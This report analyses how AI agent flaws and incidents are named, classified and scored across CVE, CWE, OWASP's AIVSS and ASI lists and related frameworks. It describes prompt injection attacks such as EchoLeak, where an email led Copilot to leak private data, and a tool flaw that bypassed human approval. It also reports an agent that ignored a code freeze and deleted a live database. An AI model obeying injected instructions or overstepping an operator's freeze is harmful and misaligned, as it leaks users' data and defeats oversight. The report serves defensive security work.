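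The boundary is still unclear in places. Suppose a coding agent reads harmless instructions written for a test system, which say to clear the database first, and clears the live database. The writer was neither an adversary nor the operator, so the action counts as uninstructed, even though the agent was following written instructions. Investigators also have to find out whether a document was malicious before they can classify what the agent did.

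The agencies also define a near-miss, an occurrence that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing one. Neither CVE nor KEV has anything similar. The agencies leave severity scores for these incidents to future work and advise each organization to set its own criteria until then.

An incident is easier to name than a flaw in one respect. It happened to a particular database at a particular time, and later changes to Replit's agent don't alter that.

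### What counts as one flaw?

A SQL injection flaw works every time someone sends the right text to the right version of a program. An agent may obey a malicious email on one attempt and ignore it on the next. Suppose it obeys an average of once in 50 attempts, and each attempt is independent. A researcher who tries the email 100 times has about a 13 percent chance of seeing no failure (0.98 to the power of 100). The vendor's staff could run the same test and honestly report that they can't reproduce the problem. An attacker who sends the email to 200 workers with such agents has a 98 percent chance that at least one agent will obey.

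Repairs are just as hard to confirm. If the vendor retrains the model and the email then fails in all 100 tests, the agent could still obey it as much as 3 percent of the time, since an agent with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing every test. CVE records list a product as affected, unaffected or unknown, and none of these fits well when an attack works about once in 50 attempts.

A second problem is how to count the flaws. A vendor might block one wording of a malicious email while another still works. The CVE Program advises its numbering authorities to ask whether two flaws can be fixed independently, and taken literally, that test would make each wording a separate flaw. The alternative is to record a single flaw, that the model obeys instructions in email, but that record would stay open as long as models read commands and data in one sequence.

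Under the CVE rules that took effect in August 2026, the ability to get past an inherently imperfect detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. A new wording that gets past a prompt injection filter would therefore not normally receive a CVE number.

EchoLeak shows what kind of agent failure can get a CVE number. The attack first got past a filter, but it also depended on Copilot placing outside email beside internal documents and on the browser loading an image from an address that the model had written. Microsoft could have stopped it at several points, but no step leaked data alone, and the CVE rules recommend one number for conditions that depend on one another. EchoLeak's number covers a path from an outsider's email to a company's documents in one product.

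Under the rules that took effect in 2024, the CVE Program barred numbering authorities from deciding whether to assign a number solely by the type of technology, and gave artificial intelligence as an example. A vendor therefore could not refuse a number merely because the product was an agent. The program also recommended assigning a number whether or not a fix was available. However, products that were never publicly available should not get numbers, so an agent that a bank builds for its own staff would normally stay outside CVE, whatever its flaws.

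Those rules also partly address the problem of models that change every week, because a record may identify an affected product by date as well as by version. Microsoft could have stated that Copilot was vulnerable until a certain day in 2025, and the record would have stayed meaningful after later changes to the model. The date would not help customers decide what to install, but investigators could use it to choose which old conversations to examine.

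### Flaws in the model or in the application

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models, argues that models themselves should almost never get CVE numbers. It proposes two questions:

1. Did the model fail at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem unique to this model, so that a number would help users find and repair it?

NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost all cases. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can feed it misleading input or try to extract information from it. NVIDIA calls such weaknesses "properties of machine learning systems as a class," so a separate number for every model would not tell anyone what to do.

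NVIDIA has an interest in this conclusion, because it would keep CVE numbers off its own models, but a better reason to doubt it is that CVE has numbered a weakness of a whole technique before. CVE-2004-2761 covers MD5, an old method for producing digital fingerprints of files, whose defects affect every product that relies on it for security. The 2024 rules cited it as an example of a vulnerability that appears as computing advances. The comparison is limited, because developers could replace MD5 with a stronger method, while agent developers have no model known to be immune to prompt injection.

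The CVE Program's rule on flaws in shared standards raises the same issue. Applied to agents, the rule would depend on whether developers can build a safe application on a model that sometimes follows strangers' instructions. If they can, by limiting what the agent can reach and do, each application that lacks those limits would get its own CVE number. If they can't, one number would cover all the applications.

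CVE's own specialists lean toward that view. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the program's AI working group told the Board in October that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The group had drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers. The drafting had taken many months, since minutes from the planning of the program's 2025 conference show that the Board was already expecting a document on the subject. In October members were still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and a final version does not appear to have been published.

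Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, describes the group's early thinking in the post *No CVE, no problem*. The group distinguished prompt injections that merely get past a detector, which generally should not receive CVE numbers, from those that cause a familiar security failure, such as exposing personal data. EchoLeak is clearly the second kind.

People don't apply this distinction consistently. Keller lists seven ChatGPT issues that could have leaked personal data among cases that typically get no CVE number, because people treat them as system behavior rather than a discrete, patchable defect. Copilot and ChatGPT are both hosted services, and both kinds of flaw could expose private information. The vendor's right to decide first whether to assign a number may explain part of the difference.

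Many existing CVE records related to AI describe ordinary software flaws. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI. A flaw in the server software that runs a model can be tied to a software version and patched like any other. Keller cites NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, whose bugs received normal CVE records.

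### Proposals for other kinds of report

Companies and researchers have suggested several ways to record what CVE leaves out. The security company Palo Alto Networks argues in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* that CVE does not cover attacks such as model poisoning and evasion, and it wants new standards for AI vulnerabilities built into CVE and similar programs. This would keep one set of names for the tools and contracts that already use them. The CVE program would also have to decide what counts as a flaw in a system that behaves differently from one attempt to the next.

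*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a separate standard report for flaws in general-purpose AI systems, and rules for researchers who look for them. Companies would accept reports on many kinds of flaws, not only security ones, and would promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules. A shared system would send each report to everyone the flaw might affect, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's.

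A report of this kind would not have to establish that a flaw is a vulnerability, so it could describe a model that gives dangerous advice or an agent that ignores a freeze. It could also state how often a failure occurs. But the standard form would not show whether two reports of similar failures in different models describe the same flaw. The researchers would get many comparable descriptions without the single shared name for each flaw that made CVE useful.

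Incident reports are the third option. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organizations to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly after a control incident. These practices are voluntary, and companies have reasons to keep embarrassing incidents private, so the number of reports would depend heavily on who chose to report.

These proposals could be used together. A company that suffered the code-freeze deletion could file an incident report for the event, a flaw report for the agent's tendency to ignore instructions, and a CVE record for the missing barrier around the database. Someone would have to link the three, and no one is responsible for that yet.

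### CWE's entries for prompts and outputs

EchoLeak's weakness class has already changed once. In August 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) listed CWE-77, command injection. The record now lists its parent, CWE-74, injection, which covers everything from SQL commands to scripts on web pages. The new label is vaguer, although MITRE advises people to choose specific entries.

A more specific entry, CWE-1427, was available. Since November 2024, it has covered improper neutralization of input used in prompts for large language models. MITRE (2024) credits the entry to Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian, with material that two other people had submitted in March and August 2023. MITRE took about 20 months from the first of these submissions to publish a class for prompt injection, which is short by the standards of CWE's early history.

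The entry covers mistakes in how a product builds a prompt that leave the model unable to distinguish a developer's instructions from outside text. MITRE warns that a different weakness may be the cause in two common situations: indirect prompt injection, in which the product takes text from a source it should not have trusted, and jailbreaking, in which a user gets the model to ignore its restrictions. EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection, which may be why the specific entry did not settle how to classify it.

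A companion entry, CWE-1426, covers products that don't properly check a generative model's output before using it. It fits another part of EchoLeak, because Copilot let the model write an image address that carried private data. A third label could concern permissions, because Copilot could see the outsider's email and confidential files at the same time. Several labels are correct at once, as with Bishop and Bailey's finger service.

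MITRE has also added AI examples to older classes. Cisco, which helps lead CWE's AI working group, describes new ones in the entries for SQL injection, path traversal and code injection, and a command injection example that starts with a model's output. If an agent writes a SQL command and a program runs it unchecked, the mistake is still SQL injection (CWE-89).

A recent flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for building agents, let a crafted prompt run Python code without the usual human approval. In versions before 0.8.5, the prompt could call the code-running tool through another tool and pass along a setting that skipped the approval. As with ordinary software flaws, users only had to upgrade to fix it. The GCVE record, CVE-2026-78379, describes the flaw as improper neutralization of input to a prompt, but the mistake seems closer to a missing permission check than to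 anything peculiar to language models. A count of prompt weaknesses that includes it would therefore mix two different problems.

The code-freeze deletion is harder to classify. No outsider's text entered the prompt, so CWE-1427 does not apply. CWE-1426 fits loosely, since nothing checked the agent's command before it ran. Older classes for excessive privileges fit better, because the agent had access its task did not require. None of these classes covers an agent that disregards an instruction. CWE classifies mistakes in a product's design and code, and nobody can identify the line of code that made the agent disregard Lemkin's freeze.

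That gap may do limited harm to people trying to prevent the next deletion, because a label such as "excessive privileges" identifies something an engineer can change today. The prompt entry, CWE-1427, is less helpful than its resemblance to SQL injection (CWE-89) suggests. Engineers can fix SQL injection with prepared statements, but the measures for CWE-1427 only make an attack less likely to work.

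### How AIVSS scores an agent

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System is based on the idea that the same technical flaw is more dangerous in an agent than in a passive program. In its example, a SQL injection flaw in a reporting tool becomes much worse if the tool is an agent that can also interpret the stolen data and email it to a competitor.

The latest known version of the OWASP AIVSS scoring system is 0.8, released on 19 March (Huang 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The security company Spektion still gave 0.8 as the current version in mid-2026.

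An analyst first scores the flaw with CVSS 4.0 and then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

- acting without human approval
- the breadth and power of its tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behavior
- decisions that are hard to trace
- memory that lasts between sessions
- the ability to take on other identities
- work with other agents
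- the ability to change its own instructions, tools or code

The total, called the factor sum, runs from 0 to 10. The formula given by OWASP is:

`AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor sum / 10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor`

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if working attack code or a detailed description exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defenses, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. By default, the threat multiplier is 0.97 and the mitigation factor is 1.00.

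The formula adds part of the gap between the flaw's CVSS score and the maximum, 10 − CVSS, depending on the agent's capabilities. The office agent that reads and sends email scores 1 each for acting without approval, taking instructions in ordinary language and behaving unpredictably. It scores 0.5 each for its limited tools, partial records, short memory and narrow view of its surroundings, so its factor sum is 5. A flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 then gets 6 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 7.94, which rounds to 7.9.

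| CVSS score of the flaw | Factor sum 0 | Factor sum 5 | Factor sum 10 | Factor sum 10, strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The first three columns of scores use the default values. At a factor sum of 10, the formula reduces to 9.7 + 0.03 × CVSS, so a trivial flaw and a disastrous one score only 0.2 points apart, and both are Critical. Even a flaw that does no harm, with a CVSS score of zero, gets 9.7.

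Strong mitigation has the opposite effect. A score can't exceed 10 before the last multiplication, so it can't exceed 6.7 after it. That makes the flaw Medium at most, even if attackers are already using it against an agent with every capability on the list. Moving from "partial" to "strong" mitigation can therefore lower a flaw's severity band. The company that owns the agent will often judge its own defenses, though OWASP requires evidence that strong defenses work under realistic conditions.

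In OWASP's ten worked examples, the AIVSS formula compresses the scale. The CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while the AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High.

The factors also count equally, which leads to odd results. In the example with the lowest CVSS score, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant so that it gives inaccurate answers. The assistant scores 0 for tools because it has none that matter here, but its factors still add up to 6.5, which raises the flaw's score from 2.1 to 7.1. Unpredictability also raises the score. An agent that obeys a malicious email every time gets 0 on that factor if its behavior is fixed, while one that obeys it once in 50 attempts may get 1. Unpredictability is a fair concern because it makes agents harder to test, but an attack that rarely works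 is usually less severe than one that always does.

OWASP acknowledges several of these limits. It warns that a one-point difference does not mean the same thing across the scale, and it tells users not to average the scores. Critics had already raised the first problem with CVSS. OWASP says the 0.67 floor was chosen by consensus and is provisional, and it plans to adjust the floor as companies report how well their defenses work. It is also developing a decision-tree method based on SSVC to accompany the scores.

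The compression is more serious because OWASP tells users to treat scores within one severity band as equivalent when they set priorities. For an agent with a factor sum of 10, the flaws scored 2.0 and 9.0 are both Critical, so a company that followed the advice would have no reason to fix the worse one first.

When an agent's capabilities account for most of a score, OWASP recommends reducing autonomy, restricting tools, shortening memory and adding human oversight before working on the technical flaw. For the online assistant, changing the agent lowers the score more than reducing the flaw's severity. If its developers cut the CVSS score from 2.1 to 1.0, the AIVSS score falls only from 7.1 to 6.7. If they instead remove the assistant's lasting memory, its ability to change its own goals and its use of wider context, the factor sum drops to 3.5 and the AIVSS score to 4.8.

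This is sensible engineering advice, and it agrees with the CVE working group's view that most problems are in the application. But it also means that an AIVSS score for a powerful agent mostly rates one company's installation, so two companies using the same product can get very different scores for the same flaw. A vendor can't publish one score for all its customers, the way Microsoft published a 9.3 for EchoLeak. Each customer would have to do its own assessment, which many CVSS users already skip.

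Neither incident can be entered directly into the AIVSS formula. EchoLeak's record has only CVSS version 3.1 scores, which OWASP tells analysts not to use. The code-freeze deletion has no CVSS score because there was no attack whose difficulty an analyst could rate. AIVSS does describe this danger, in a scenario where an agent takes a request to clear a cache as an order to delete a computer's root directory. But even without a score, Replit chose the kind of measures OWASP recommends. It announced a barrier between the agent and live data and a mode in which the agent cannot act.

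## Will the agent lists converge?

EchoLeak has one CVE number that every database uses, but two conflicting severity scores. Lists can therefore converge in one respect and not in another, so it helps to judge convergence separately at four levels.

| Level | What organizations would share | What happened with software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Names | One identifier for each flaw or incident | CVE numbers became nearly universal, and newer databases kept them |
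| Categories | One set of classes | CWE absorbed earlier schemes, though people still choose different entries for the same flaw |
| Scores | One way to rate severity | CVSS became the common method, with several versions in use and results that differ |
| Requirements | One set of duties | The card industry, US agencies and the EU each set their own |

Software security converged most on names and least on requirements. An administrator can still follow several sets of rules at once because findings under each usually refer to the same CVE numbers.

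### The argument for convergence

CVE's history suggests an argument with three premises:

1. People who secure agents use several tools and lists, and need to combine the results.
2. A neutral body offers a free common reference.
3. Other publishers link to that reference, because this is cheaper than matching every list to every other.

People do need to combine agent lists. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes the catalog of Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, and links a single risk, the leaking of personal information, to seven outside frameworks. But these users have a different need from MITRE's staff in 1999, who had to know when two scanners had found the same flaw. Most agent findings concern one company's own combination of model, tools and permissions. OWASP's report format for AIVSS, its scoring system for agents, includes an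 identifier such as "VULN-001" for each finding. Thousands of companies could each have a VULN-001 without confusion, since nobody outside the company needs to look it up.

These companies mostly need to show an auditor, insurer or regulator that one piece of work satisfies several frameworks. A crosswalk can do that without any list changing.

The problem with the second premise is that there are too many neutral bodies. In 1999 MITRE's free list filled a gap, but OWASP, NIST and MITRE now all publish free catalogs of AI risks or attacks, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite a count of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies. OWASP also says in its AIVSS document that industry, standards bodies and researchers have no widely accepted definition of agentic AI.

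The third premise has better evidence. The ASI Top 10 is only a year old, but insurers' researchers, auditors and OWASP's other projects already link to it. Leung and colleagues write that the AI security literature "has converged on a small set of authoritative threat catalogs." They mean three OWASP lists, MITRE's ATLAS, and the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta," a warning about systems that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out.

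This agreement about which catalogs to consult is still far from agreement about categories, as the paper's own list of 55 threats shows. It has separate entries for prompt injection and indirect prompt injection, which almost always occur together for insurance purposes, and for AI worms, which are largely a way of spreading indirect prompt injection. Leung and colleagues kept them separate so that underwriters could trace each threat back to the OWASP or MITRE entry they already used. They admit that the total partly reflects how finely the catalogs divide threats.

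### Numbers that refer to a rank

The agent lists consist of categories, unlike CVE, which succeeded as a list of individual flaws without categories. ATLAS includes case studies to illustrate techniques, but MITRE does not try to give every incident an entry.

OWASP therefore had to use older sources to find incidents for its 2026 list of risks in language model applications. It collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the new edition by the security company Invicti. About 14 percent of them lacked enough detail to classify.

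The numbers in OWASP's lists also make poor names because they are ranks. LLM03 was Supply Chain in the 2025 edition and is Excessive Agency, formerly LLM06, in the 2026 edition. Only the first two of the ten numbers kept their meaning. OWASP attaches the year, as in LLM03:2026, which solves the problem as long as everybody copies the year. The ASI Top 10 will have the same problem if its second edition changes the order.

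Flaws in agent products used by multiple customers will probably keep getting CVE numbers, as EchoLeak did. That extends the old convergence on names to a new kind of product. The convergence doesn't cover events such as Replit's agent deleting a database, which has no shared identifier in any of these lists.

### OWASP's two agent lists

OWASP has two ten-item lists of agent risks, the ASI Top 10 and the "core risks" in AIVSS. They should be the easiest pair to match, because they come from one organization and, according to the AIVSS document, the ASI Top 10 is largely based on the core risks. OWASP's crosswalk gives each ASI entry one primary match and two secondary ones.

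The table follows each ASI entry to its primary match and back again.

| ASI entry | Primary match in AIVSS | ASI entries that share this match |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation | ASI01 |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Agentic AI Tool Misuse | ASI02, ASI05 |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Agent Access Control Violation | ASI03, ASI10 |
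| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Agent Supply Chain and Dependency Risk | ASI04 |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Agentic AI Tool Misuse | ASI02, ASI05 |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Agent Memory and Context Manipulation | ASI06 |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agent Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation | ASI07 |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Agent Cascading Failures | ASI08 |
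| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Agent Identity Impersonation | ASI09 |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Agent Access Control Violation | ASI03, ASI10 |

Six of the ten ASI entries return to themselves when mapped to AIVSS and back. The other four do not. For example, a company with 12 findings under ASI03 and 8 under ASI10 would have 20 under Agent Access Control Violation, and would have to reread all 20 to separate them. Two AIVSS risks, Agent Untraceability and Insecure Agent Critical Systems Interaction, are not the primary match for any ASI entry, so a finding that starts there has no obvious place in the ASI Top 10. Using the secondary matches gives those two risks a place but makes mapping back harder, because Agent Access Control Violation then leads to five different ASI entries.

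AIVSS has no separate category for Rogue Agents because OWASP treats it there as a condition that emerges when access control, traceability and goal enforcement all fail. That position is reasonable, but it reflects a disagreement about what kind of thing Rogue Agents is, which better wording can't resolve.

The lists also differ in order. Changing an agent's goal ranks first in the ASI Top 10 and last in AIVSS, which OWASP says it orders by experts' severity judgments. When OWASP surveyed AIVSS contributors in December 2025, they put the same risk among the top three. The average ratings of the ten risks were close together, spanning at most 31 percent of the scale, so the experts may not have had strong views about the order.

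### EchoLeak in seven catalogs

In EchoLeak, an outsider's email made Copilot write private data into an image address. The next table places EchoLeak in several catalogs. The CVE and CWE labels come from the published record. The other labels are the closest fits, and another analyst might choose differently.

| Catalog | Entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | Nothing that a search for the number can't find |
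| CWE | CWE-74, injection | That a language model was involved |
| OWASP's 2026 LLM list | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Improper Output Handling | That all three were parts of one attack |
| ASI Top 10 | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | What the attacker gained |
| AIVSS core risks | Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation | What the attacker gained |
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection, under privacy | How the data left Copilot |
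| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection, then techniques for the later steps | The mistakes in Copilot that let each step work |

EchoLeak fits Improper Output Handling because it relied on a program automatically loading outside resources named in a model's output. Invicti reports that OWASP extended the entry to cover this kind of loading in 2026.

It is less clear that the ASI Top 10 applies. OWASP now divides its LLM and agent lists by whether the model is a component of an application or acts on its own. Copilot only answered a question, which makes it look like a component, but it searched the worker's files to do so. OWASP advises that neither list covers everything alone.

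Suppose a company files EchoLeak under NIST's entry for indirect prompt injection and reports it to an insurer that uses the ASI Top 10. The crosswalk maps that entry to ASI01. An email that only stops an agent from working would also be labeled ASI01, and so might a malicious instruction that a user types directly. The insurer can't tell from the label that private data leaked, although this may decide which policy covers the loss. If the report also gives the CVE number, the insurer can look up the details, and it hardly matters that the categories don't match.

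Replit's deletion has no shared number to identify it, so two reports could put it in different categories with nothing to show that they describe the same event. OWASP classifies a similar case, in which an agent misread a request to clear a cache, as Agentic AI Tool Misuse. An analyst who focused on the agent's disobedience might instead choose Rogue Agents, which the crosswalk maps to Agent Access Control Violation.

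### Agent risks in 18 frameworks

Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared the eight public categories of Eticas's catalog with 18 frameworks, including laws, standards and research catalogs. Bias, privacy and security each have close matches in at least ten frameworks. Agent risks have close matches in five: the ASI Top 10, a profile for agents from the Cloud Security Alliance, the agent standard AIUC-1, IBM's AI Risk Atlas, and AIR 2024, a research catalog built from government and company policies. The paper's comparison table marks AIR 2024 as a close match, but its discussion leaves it out. The EU's AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework have only weaker matches, and the other 11 frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, have none.

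The paper's explanation is timing. Laws and standards take years to negotiate, and agents came into wide use within about 18 months. If so, the small number of purpose-built lists is mildly good news for convergence, since fewer publishers would have to agree. But Eticas's own auditors judged the matches, measuring the other frameworks against Eticas's categories. A framework that divides the subject differently could appear to cover less than it does.

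The paper also grades each match as exact, close, broader, narrower or merely related, much as Mann and Christey did for vulnerability entries. Leaking personal information has exact matches in four of the seven frameworks. Unequal treatment of protected groups has ten links to other frameworks, none of them exact. Galdon Clavell and colleagues do not equate a harm with a duty, such as ISO's requirement to assess an AI system's impact. For the same reason, risks in the ASI Top 10 can be cross-referenced with management duties in ISO/IEC 42001 but never merged with them into single entries.

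Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that the field needs "multiple frameworks, not convergence on one." Researchers want full catalogs, developers want risks arranged by stage of development, policymakers want principles, and auditors want risks they can test. Eticas sells audits that span many frameworks, so the conclusion suits its business. It is still partly right, because these groups do different work. But their needs are a stronger reason to arrange risks differently than to list different risks. CWE already has views that arrange the same weaknesses differently for different users.

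### Scores and requirements

AIVSS has little direct competition as a score for agents, so it could become the common method by default. It also starts from CVSS, which security teams already know. Even then, companies could not compare their scores, because each score reflects one company's setup.

Auditors may also want to measure how often an attack works. Eticas tested its method on published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4, which had email addresses in its context. The model disclosed the addresses in 0 percent of trials when it was shown no example of a disclosure, 51 percent after one example, and 84 percent after three. Eticas turned these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5 and gave the model the worst grade, E, because the worst result determines the grade. AIVSS has a factor for unpredictable behavior but no field for an attack's success rate, so its score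 could not reflect the difference between 51 and 84 percent.

Eticas has published its thresholds for this risk but keeps most of its other thresholds private. In 2004 the advisory council that commissioned CVSS warned that a closed standard would not survive. A score can't become a shared standard if its thresholds are private.

Shared requirements look further off. Insurers could impose them, but they are moving in different directions. Leung and colleagues found that some insurers offer cover for AI mistakes, some offer it for AI models that become less accurate over time, and others exclude AI from their policies. These findings are based on insurers' public statements, which may differ from their contracts.

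AIUC-1 is the most interesting candidate. It comes from AIUC, a startup that sells insurance for AI agents. OWASP lists a two-way crosswalk between AIUC-1's requirements and the ASI Top 10, and has published another between AIUC-1 and AIVSS. A company could go from an ASI entry to a requirement directly or through AIVSS, and might arrive at different requirements because the two OWASP lists don't match one to one.

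### Crosswalks as a route or a substitute

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 entries from four lists to 25 frameworks. An earlier version, described in PkgStats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, had 41 entries from three lists. Mapping four lists to 25 frameworks creates 100 pairs to maintain. If all 29 documents linked to one common reference, as Mann and Christey proposed for vulnerability databases, there would be only 29 mappings.

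For the 2026 LLM list, OWASP instead replaced the links after each entry with a single appendix that maps the list to nine frameworks and gives the version used for each. Invicti names the nine. Three are OWASP's own (the ASI Top 10, AIVSS and a list of data security risks), three are MITRE's, two are NIST's and one is the Cloud Security Alliance's. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* is therefore wrong to call the nine external.

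Fixing the versions keeps the mapping accurate, because a change to ATLAS can't silently make it wrong. But the mapping can soon go out of date, since MITRE may revise ATLAS several times a year. Somebody has to redo the work for each edition.

Crosswalks could still lead to convergence. People who match two lists find where the definitions clash, and the new boundary between OWASP's LLM and agent lists may have come from such work. If most publishers keep mapping to the ASI Top 10, it could become the common reference without anyone deciding that it should. MITRE built CWE partly by merging competing taxonomies, but it had government money and editorial control over the merged list, and nobody has both for the agent lists.

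For now, crosswalks probably weaken the pressure to merge. A company that can satisfy its auditor with a table mapping one list to another has no reason to ask OWASP and NIST to agree, and each publisher can keep the structure its own readers like. This hurts people who want to count incidents across organizations, and they have the least influence over buyers. Over the next few years, the lists will most likely share names for flaws in widely used products but keep separate categories joined by crosswalks. They may also adopt a common scoring method, though few people would be able to compare the scores.

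### Evidence to watch for

Some developments would count against this forecast and in favor of fuller convergence:

- NIST uses ATLAS or ASI identifiers for the agent attacks in the final version of SP 2400-102, or MITRE and OWASP adopt NIST's.
- OWASP merges its two agent lists, or lets analysts enter ASI numbers in AIVSS reports, whose format now accepts only the ten core risks.
- Two organizations that report the same agent incident separately attach the same identifier to it, including when there was no attacker.
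- Analysts label a set of incidents under one list, other analysts label them under a second, and the crosswalk correctly predicts most of the second group's labels.

Other developments would suggest that the lists are staying separate. OWASP might assign the ASI numbers to different risks in the next edition, as it did with the LLM list. Publishers might release more agent lists, each with its own crosswalk, and insurers and auditors might accept those crosswalks for years without asking for a common list. A crosswalk that covers more frameworks would not settle the question, because coverage can grow whether the lists are converging or diverging.

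## Will the agent lists stay fixed while the technology changes?

A company that relies on a list usually relies on one edition of it. Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent that books appointments, and the contract requires the vendor to test the agent against every entry in the 2026 edition of OWASP's ASI Top 10. A testing firm writes tests for the ten entries, an auditor makes a ten-row checklist, and the hospital's insurer adds ten questions to its application form.

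Then OWASP publishes a second edition that splits one entry in two and drops another. The testing firm could write new tests, but its customers' contracts still require the old ones. The hospital can't demand the new tests without reopening the contract. The auditor waits for clients to ask, and the insurer wants answers it can compare with last year's. All of them may think the new edition is better, but none gains by switching first.

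The publisher may also become cautious, because every change now costs other people money. A list can therefore become fixed because its publisher stops revising it or because its users stay on an old edition. CVSS is mainly an example of the second.

### Seven more years of CVSS version 2

FIRST released version 3.0 of CVSS in June 2015, but NIST kept giving new flaws version 2 scores until July 2022, partly because CISA policies relied on them. For much of that time, NIST analysts scored each flaw under both versions. Because NIST did this extra work, CISA had little reason to update its policies quickly.

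| Old version | Successor released | Who still used the old version | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June 2015 | NIST, for new flaws until July 2022 | 7 years |
| 2 | June 2015 | Tenable, for the MOVEit flaw of June 2023 | 8 years |
| 3.1 | November 2023 | Microsoft and NIST, for EchoLeak in June 2025 | 19 months |

Tenable and NIST published their CVSS version 2 scores beside newer ones, while EchoLeak has no version 4.0 score. The format for CVE records has separate fields for versions 2.0, 3.0, 3.1 and 4.0, so publishers can use any of them. This keeps old software working but removes much of the pressure to switch to newer versions.

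Rules that use CVSS scores have changed at different speeds. The payment card industry has kept its pass mark of 4.0 through several versions, while CISA stopped using CVSS to set its deadlines after seven years.

The delays did limited harm because every version rates the same flaws, even if the scores differ. An old edition of an agent list could do more harm if it left out a kind of attack that appeared after publication.

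### Requiring the latest edition

The hospital could have avoided its problem by requiring the current edition, as New York's draft contract clause did with the CWE Top 25. But this works only if users have the resources to keep up with new editions.

SP 800-171 is NIST's list of security requirements for companies that hold sensitive government information. The US Defense Department used to require many contractors to follow whichever edition was in force when it asked for bids. In May 2024, days before NIST released Revision 3, the department told its contracting officers to stay with Revision 2, from 2020, to give contractors more time to adjust. That October, it wrote Revision 2 into the regulation for its new certification program.

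The department had good reasons to abandon the "latest edition" rule, since contractors had spent years preparing for Revision 2. But it did so just when the rule would have required them to move to a new edition.

When a federal agency makes an outside document part of a regulation, federal rules limit the agency to the edition it has approved. Later revisions have no legal force until the agency amends the regulation.

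### The proposal to write CVE into law

The 2026 debate in Congress was about fixing how the CVE catalog is governed. After the contract scare of 2025, Representatives Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides proposed Amendment 812 to the annual defense bill. Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member who formerly worked at CISA, went through the text for the security company runZero (2026).

MITRE now operates CVE, CISA funds it from year to year, and its Board of 21 full members and three liaisons governs itself. The amendment would put CISA in charge and limit the Board to 15 members. Up to seven would have permanent seats, including the directors of CISA and NIST or their delegates. CISA's director would appoint the rest, and at least five of the first appointees would have to come from the existing Board. The director could remove members only for causes such as neglect of duty. CISA and NIST would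 also write a ten-year plan to modernize CVE and NVD.

Supporters can point to steadier funding, because money Congress provided for CVE would not expire at the end of a fiscal year. Beardsley also wants a Board with the authority to make the program's operator improve its records. Beardsley might lose a seat under the amendment but thinks ending indefinite terms would probably be healthy.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that CISA officials saw value in a firmer legal basis for the program but warned against rules that would make it harder to adapt. The Board's proposed membership illustrates their concern. The amendment calls for members including foreign officials, academics, independent researchers, software experts and specialists in industrial systems. By Beardsley's account, it does not mention AI specialists, who would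 have to qualify under another heading. Beardsley also points out that the text doesn't address the flood of flaws that AI tools find, and doubts that such a problem should wait for a ten-year plan.

CISA has a stake in this warning. Its cybersecurity chief, Nick Andersen, had already argued in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that leadership of CVE belongs to CISA, and a law with few details would leave the agency more freedom. But a law that put CVE firmly under CISA could push other countries toward their own numbering systems. Beardsley takes this danger seriously but notes that foreign governments cooperate readily with NASA and the US weather agency, NOAA.

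The amendment would set in law who governs CVE, but the program could still revise its rules for counting flaws and the format of its records. The greater danger is that Congress might be slow to correct a mistake in the law, and the amendment's own progress supports that worry. On 30 June the House rejected the procedural rule for debating the defense bill, so members never discussed Amendment 812.

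The House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212, apparently without the CVE provision. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists no floor amendment adding it. The Senate's draft does not mention CVE. Democrats had blocked that draft in a dispute over the war with Iran, according to The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*. The two chambers still have to reconcile their versions, and negotiators could add the provision then.

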